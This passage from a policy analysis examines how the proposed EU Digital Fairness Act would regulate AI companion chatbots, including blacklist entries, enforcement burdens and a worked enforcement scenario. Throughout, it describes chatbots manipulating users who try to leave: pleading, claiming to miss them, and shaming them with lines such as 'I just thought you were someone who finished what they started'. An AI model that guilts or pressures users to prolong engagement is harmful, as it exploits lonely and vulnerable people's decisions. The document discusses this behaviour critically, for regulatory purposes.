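Article 10(1) contains the broad duty. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid traders to design or run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including private companion apps that Article 25 does not cover because they are not platforms.

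The blacklist, in Part III of Annex I, contains ten designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. An authority would have to prove only that a firm used one. The firm could not defend itself by showing that the design had harmed nobody, as it could under Braithwaite's scheme.

Article 10(3) would let the Commission add or change entries by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that Parliament or the member states can block. Until now only the legislature could change the blacklist, and it was slow. In April 2018 the Commission proposed a directive that eventually added fake reviews and other practices, and the new entries did not apply until May 2022. By comparison, the Commission published a draft delegated act on researchers' access to platform data in October 2024, and the act took effect a year later.

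Anti-circumvention provisions also support the list. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 29 as a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest platforms, has a similar clause.

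Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of that chapter unfair in itself. If a firm broke one of the chapter's specific duties, for example by failing to label an influencer's post as an advertisement, an authority would not have to prove a lack of professional diligence or a likely effect on consumers, both of which the general clause requires. This would save the authority little work under Article 10(1), because proving a breach of that article already requires proving a likely effect on consumers.

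The Commission also wants to enforce the Act itself, which is the main reason for choosing a regulation. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that a separate reform could lead to fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### Does it reach companion chatbots?

Several parts of the Act would apply to companion apps, although it is not specifically about chatbots. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. If the new Act follows that definition, a companion app is an interface, and its owner operates it even when the model generates a plea to stay that no person wrote. Article 3(3) would also establish that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision, a reading that so far only the Commission's non-binding guidance supports. A free app that talks a user out of leaving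 would therefore be influencing a decision that the law protects.

Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions" among them. A leaked draft was more specific about AI. According to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, it covered systems that simulate personal relationships to keep people interacting, and it gave users a right to switch those functions off. For minors, the proposed KIDS Act would go further by restricting relationship features that are likely to create dependence.

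The blacklist fits AI companions less well. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported the entries two days before the Commission published the proposal, and Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists all ten. Six concern shopping tricks, such as those involving prices, stock and preselected options. The other four could apply at least partly to a companion.

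| Entry in the leaked draft | Could it cover a companion? |
|---|---|
| Constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have made | Perhaps, if the chatbot pleads again after a second goodbye |
| Presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice | Doubtful, since a user who says goodbye may not be refusing an offer |
| Misleading notifications suggesting that someone has contacted the user | Arguable for "I was thinking of you", since no person was |
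| Making cancellation disproportionately harder than signing up | Yes for a subscription, but not for a conversation |

The ten entries would probably not cover a single plea or the teaser that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. An authority that wanted to act against either would have to use the broad duty, or the Commission would have to add an entry.

The proposal might help lonely adults more than the AI Act does. The proposal's vulnerability test covers age, disability, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A 45-year-old man who talks to an AI companion every night after his wife's death could qualify. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, because exhaustion or loneliness can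 make someone easier to influence without amounting to a grave misfortune.

### Criticisms of the proposal

Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power to update the list but would move that power from Articles 10 and 17 to Article 5, so that it covered every practice, whatever the technology. Under Articles 10 and 17, the Commission could revise the digital entries but not the older parts of the blacklist. Suppose the Commission lists a chatbot's plea to a departing user, and a firm then pays call-centre staff to read the same plea over the phone. The Commission could not add the phone call by delegated act, so adding it would need new legislation.

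Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objects that users would still have to protect themselves. Article 17 mostly requires firms to provide an off switch. The Commission considered making firms turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. Respondents chose to take part, so this does not show what the public wants.

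The German journalist Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, thinks the off switches could become as tiresome as cookie banners. The comparison is fair, but companion apps have the added problem that simulating a relationship is most of what they do, so someone who switches that off has little reason to keep the app. The people most attached to their chatbot seem least likely to use the switch.

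An off switch could also weaken the broad duty, because a firm might argue that the user could have turned the pleas off at any time. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that the switch should not become a defence for manipulation and wants the law to clarify how Article 17 relates to the bans. A sentence in Article 17 stating that a firm that provides the switch can still breach Article 10 would be enough.

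ITIF (2026), a think tank that has criticised American chatbot laws, makes the industry's objection. It argues that no clinical evidence shows that the features in Article 17 cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could make books and television addictive too. This is a reasonable complaint about Article 17, but it does not affect Article 10, under which an authority could act against a manipulative goodbye without deciding whether anyone was addicted.

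The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls the proposed deadline short, because firms would have to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet within 12 months of the Act's entry into force. Firms had two years to prepare for the GDPR. But they will also have the months or years of negotiation before the Act enters into force, and a companion app can replace a goodbye message that pleads with users to stay much faster than an online shop can rebuild its checkout.

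The same blog raises a constitutional question about delegated acts. Article 290 of the EU's founding treaty lets the Commission change only the non-essential elements of a law, and what counts as essential is disputed. In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legislature must make political choices itself, including some that seriously affect fundamental rights. Adding a new kind of fake countdown clock to the blacklist looks like a technical update, but banning a chatbot from expressing affection to adults looks more like a political choice, and it affects what people may read and hear. The Commission's power to add entries would therefore be safest if used for narrow ones that resemble those the legislature has already approved.

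Some governments doubt that the EU needs a new regulation. According to the Chinese report on the draft, Germany wanted to amend the existing directive instead. The report also gives the Commission's estimate that compliance would cost firms €678 million a year, against benefits of €13.7 billion. Those benefits include the value of lost time, which is hard to price when someone partly enjoyed the hour they spent talking to an AI companion.

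### Other ways to connect a duty and a list

The Digital Fairness Act connects its general duty to its list of banned features through an updating power and a ban on circumvention. Legislatures can also combine the two in several other ways, each of which shifts some of the work or risk to someone else.

A rebuttable presumption changes who loses when the evidence is incomplete. The authority proves a simple fact, and the law treats the firm as in breach unless the firm proves otherwise. New EU product liability rules, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, work this way. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence about a product, the court presumes that the product was defective. A chatbot law could say:

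> If users stay in a conversation substantially longer after a chatbot's reply to their goodbye than after a plain goodbye, the operator is presumed to have manipulated them unless it proves otherwise.

Reversing the burden of proof suits chatbots because the firm holds the conversation logs and can run the comparison cheaply. EDRi (2025) covers this reversal in its background paper on the Act. But honest firms bear the cost. If a language-tutoring chatbot answers "bye" with a funny correction and pupils stay to ask about it, the firm has to pay for a study to show that they wanted to stay. A small developer may remove the joke instead.

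Safe harbours shift risk away from firms, because a firm that meets a stated condition is protected from liability even if harm follows. Under COPPA, the American children's privacy law, a firm can join an industry programme approved by the FTC. If the firm follows the programme, the FTC treats it as complying with its rules. This arrangement relies on the programme to monitor its members. In 2021 the FTC removed a programme run by the company Aristotle from its approved list, after warning that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

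A safe harbour for goodbyes might protect any operator that tests its chatbot every three months and finds that it pleads with users to stay in fewer than 1 in 10,000 goodbyes. An app with a million goodbyes a day could send almost 100 pleas a day without losing protection. That may be a good trade-off if most apps now plead in a quarter of goodbyes. But the operator would also be protected if its chatbot switched to a form of pressure that the test did not count, so the safe harbour should cover only the behaviour tested.

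Guidance explains how an authority reads the broad duty without changing it. It is easy to revise, but a court can disagree with it. The Commission waited five years before proposing to make its 2021 reading of transactional decisions binding, and during that time a firm that disagreed could contest that reading in court.

Technical standards let specialists settle details that legislators cannot. The engineering association IEEE has a recommended practice aimed at products like companions, IEEE 7014.1-2026. It covers emulated empathy, meaning software that acts as if it understood a person's feelings, in general-purpose AI that people use as a partner. In IEEE's terms, a recommended practice mostly states what developers *should* do, while a full standard states what they *shall* do. A firm can depart from a "should" for a good reason, so a court would find it hard to rule that the firm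 had broken it. A statute that cited the document would have to specify which recommendations were compulsory.

The EU gives standards legal force in another way. Under the AI Act, a firm that follows a standard the Commission has requested and officially listed is presumed to meet the matching requirements. These standards come from three European bodies, so the IEEE document would not qualify by itself. Those bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards. Standards are better suited to settling questions of measurement, such as how many conversations an inspector needs or what counts as a goodbye, than to deciding how much emotional pressure is acceptable. The people who write them often work for the firms that will use them.

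Sunset and review clauses deal with rules that become outdated. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, while a review clause only requires someone to reassess it. The AI Act, for example, requires the Commission to assess the Act's list of prohibited practices every year, but changing the list takes new legislation. Sunsets would suit entries based on thin evidence, such as limits on memory. They are riskier for well-supported entries, because firms can wait for them to expire and a busy legislature may not renew a rule that still works. For a rule against chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye, a review every three years using current models would probably be enough to notice if people had stopped responding to the pleas.

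### One plea taken through every layer

Suppose an adult uses a companion app that answers "good night" with "Please don't go, I hate it when you leave", and that the Digital Fairness Act is in force as proposed. The times below are estimates, based on earlier cases where there are any.

| Stage | Who has to prove what | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission lists pleas after a goodbye | The Commission justifies the entry; no firm is on trial | A year |
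| An authority enforces the entry | The authority shows that the chatbot made a listed plea | Two or three months |
| The firm rewords the plea | Nobody proves anything | Days or weeks |
| The authority applies the broad duty | The authority shows that the new wording is likely to manipulate users or distort their behaviour | A few weeks for a trial, two years or more for a contested case |
| The Commission lists the new wording | The Commission justifies the change | A year |

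The Commission would start with a new entry for the blacklist. Using the invented clause on goodbyes, it might read:

> Operating a chatbot that, after a consumer indicates they want to end a conversation, asks them to stay, states or implies that leaving will harm the chatbot, or offers a reward or withheld information as a reason to continue. This does not apply to a reasonable response to signs that the consumer is at risk of serious harm.

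To add an entry to the list, the Commission would have to consult experts and the public, then give Parliament and the member states time to object. It would need evidence that the entry is justified, and De Freitas and colleagues' experiments would supply some. A firm could ask the EU courts to annul the entry, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless a court suspended it.

Once the entry applies, an authority's staff can run the 600-conversation goodbye test, and one plea is enough to establish a breach. They do not have to show that anyone stayed longer or felt manipulated. The firm can argue that the transcript is wrong, that the user had not said goodbye, or that the user seemed to be in danger. For the last defense, it would have to point to the signs of danger. A one-month order like those the CNIL issued over cookie banners would be realistic.

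The firm complies with the entry on the list of banned features, and its chatbot now answers "good night" with "Of course. I just thought you were someone who finished what they started." This reply shames the user, which the entry does not cover, without asking the user to stay, mentioning any harm to the chatbot or offering anything.

The authority could first try the anti-circumvention ban, which would require it to show that the firm's conduct undermined compliance with the entry. The case is fairly strong if internal messages show that staff looked for a line that would keep users talking without breaking the rule. The firm would answer that it had obeyed the entry, and that Article 29 cannot extend a precise list to similar conduct. The case is harder if nobody chose the line and the model learned it in training. Article 29 covers "any conduct", so the authority could argue that training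 a model to lengthen conversations counts as conduct, but a court would have to agree.

The broad duty in Article 10(1) does not depend on how the wording came about. The authority has to show that the reply is likely to manipulate people or to distort their decision to leave. A small trial could do this. Suppose that 20% of people are still talking a minute after a plain goodbye, and 30% after the reproach. The formula for the dependence trial also works here:

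2.8² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

The authority would need about 290 people in each group, or 580 in all. Paying them $20 an hour for 15 minutes each would cost about $2,900, a tiny fraction of the cost of the dependence trial. The effect of one reply on one decision is much easier to measure than the effect of a whole product over a month.

The firm may say that people stayed because the reply amused them. The authority should also record how many participants repeat that they want to leave, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and ask participants whether they felt pressured. Even with good evidence, the case could take years, as those against X and Amazon did.

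Delay matters because the fine is capped. Suppose the firm has a turnover of €50 million a year and the reproach brings in an extra €200,000 a month. The highest possible fine, 6% of turnover, would be €3 million, which the firm would earn back in 15 months. If the case took two years, the reproach would bring in €4.8 million. The authority could limit the gain with a temporary order to stop using the reply. The EU's current cooperation rules require member states to give their consumer authorities the power to adopt interim measures where consumers collectively face a risk of serious harm, though a firm would dispute whether the harm from a reproach is that serious.

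The Commission could then add "or criticises the consumer for leaving" to the entry. If it waited for a two-year case to end, the new words would apply about three years after the authority began. If it started work when the trial results arrived, it could finish in little more than a year, but it would have to defend the addition with those results alone because the courts would not yet have decided the case.

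The new words are not retroactive, so the authority still needs the broad duty for everything the firm did before they took effect. After that date, it can again prove a breach with one transcript. The firm may find yet another wording, but a ban on anything that "pressures the consumer in any other way" would not solve the problem, because two people might disagree about what counts as pressure. An inspector could no longer check the entry by reading a transcript, and it would become a second broad duty.

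### When the combination fails

Layers can overlap so much that it is unclear which one applies. If the user in this example were 15, the same plea might fall under Articles 10 and 17 of the Digital Fairness Act, the KIDS Act and the AI Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerability. A privacy regulator might also take an interest in the app's use of the child's data. Domínguez de Olazábal says the overlapping rules and enforcement authorities need clarification.

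Apple, Google, TikTok and other large firms have used this argument against the whole Act, telling the Commission that existing law already addresses the harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The objection has some force for a firm that has to answer four authorities about one sentence, but it is weaker as a reason to do nothing, since existing laws left companion apps largely outside Article 25. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that authorities may punish the same conduct under two laws if they coordinate and keep the total penalty proportionate. A drafter could reduce the problem further by naming one authority to lead each case.

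A list can also weaken the broad duty if people treat it as complete. A firm's lawyer may reasonably tell a product team to check its design against the ten entries and stop there. Authorities are also tempted to rely on the list, because a case against a listed design takes months to prove instead of the years needed for an unlisted one. An agency that must report how many cases it closes each year will prefer the list. The law can state that a design is not fair merely because it is not on the list. That would correct the lawyer's advice, but it would not give the agency more staff, so a legislature might also set money aside for cases under the broad duty.

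The updating power is useful only if someone uses it. By 2024 the FTC's 1973 subscription rule covered hardly any sellers. The European Commission could extend the blacklist but would not have to, and each extension would take officials' time and provoke objections from industry. New York's attorney general has a similar choice under S9051B.

A legislature could let consumer groups and researchers request that a new design be added to the list, using test results as evidence. The Commission would have to accept or reject each request within six months and publish its reasons. Firms could submit evidence too, including evidence that an existing entry is no longer useful. The requests would take staff time, and some would be weak, so the law might require each one to include a trial that others can repeat. Testing a single goodbye reply this way costs a few thousand euros, which a consumer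 group could afford.
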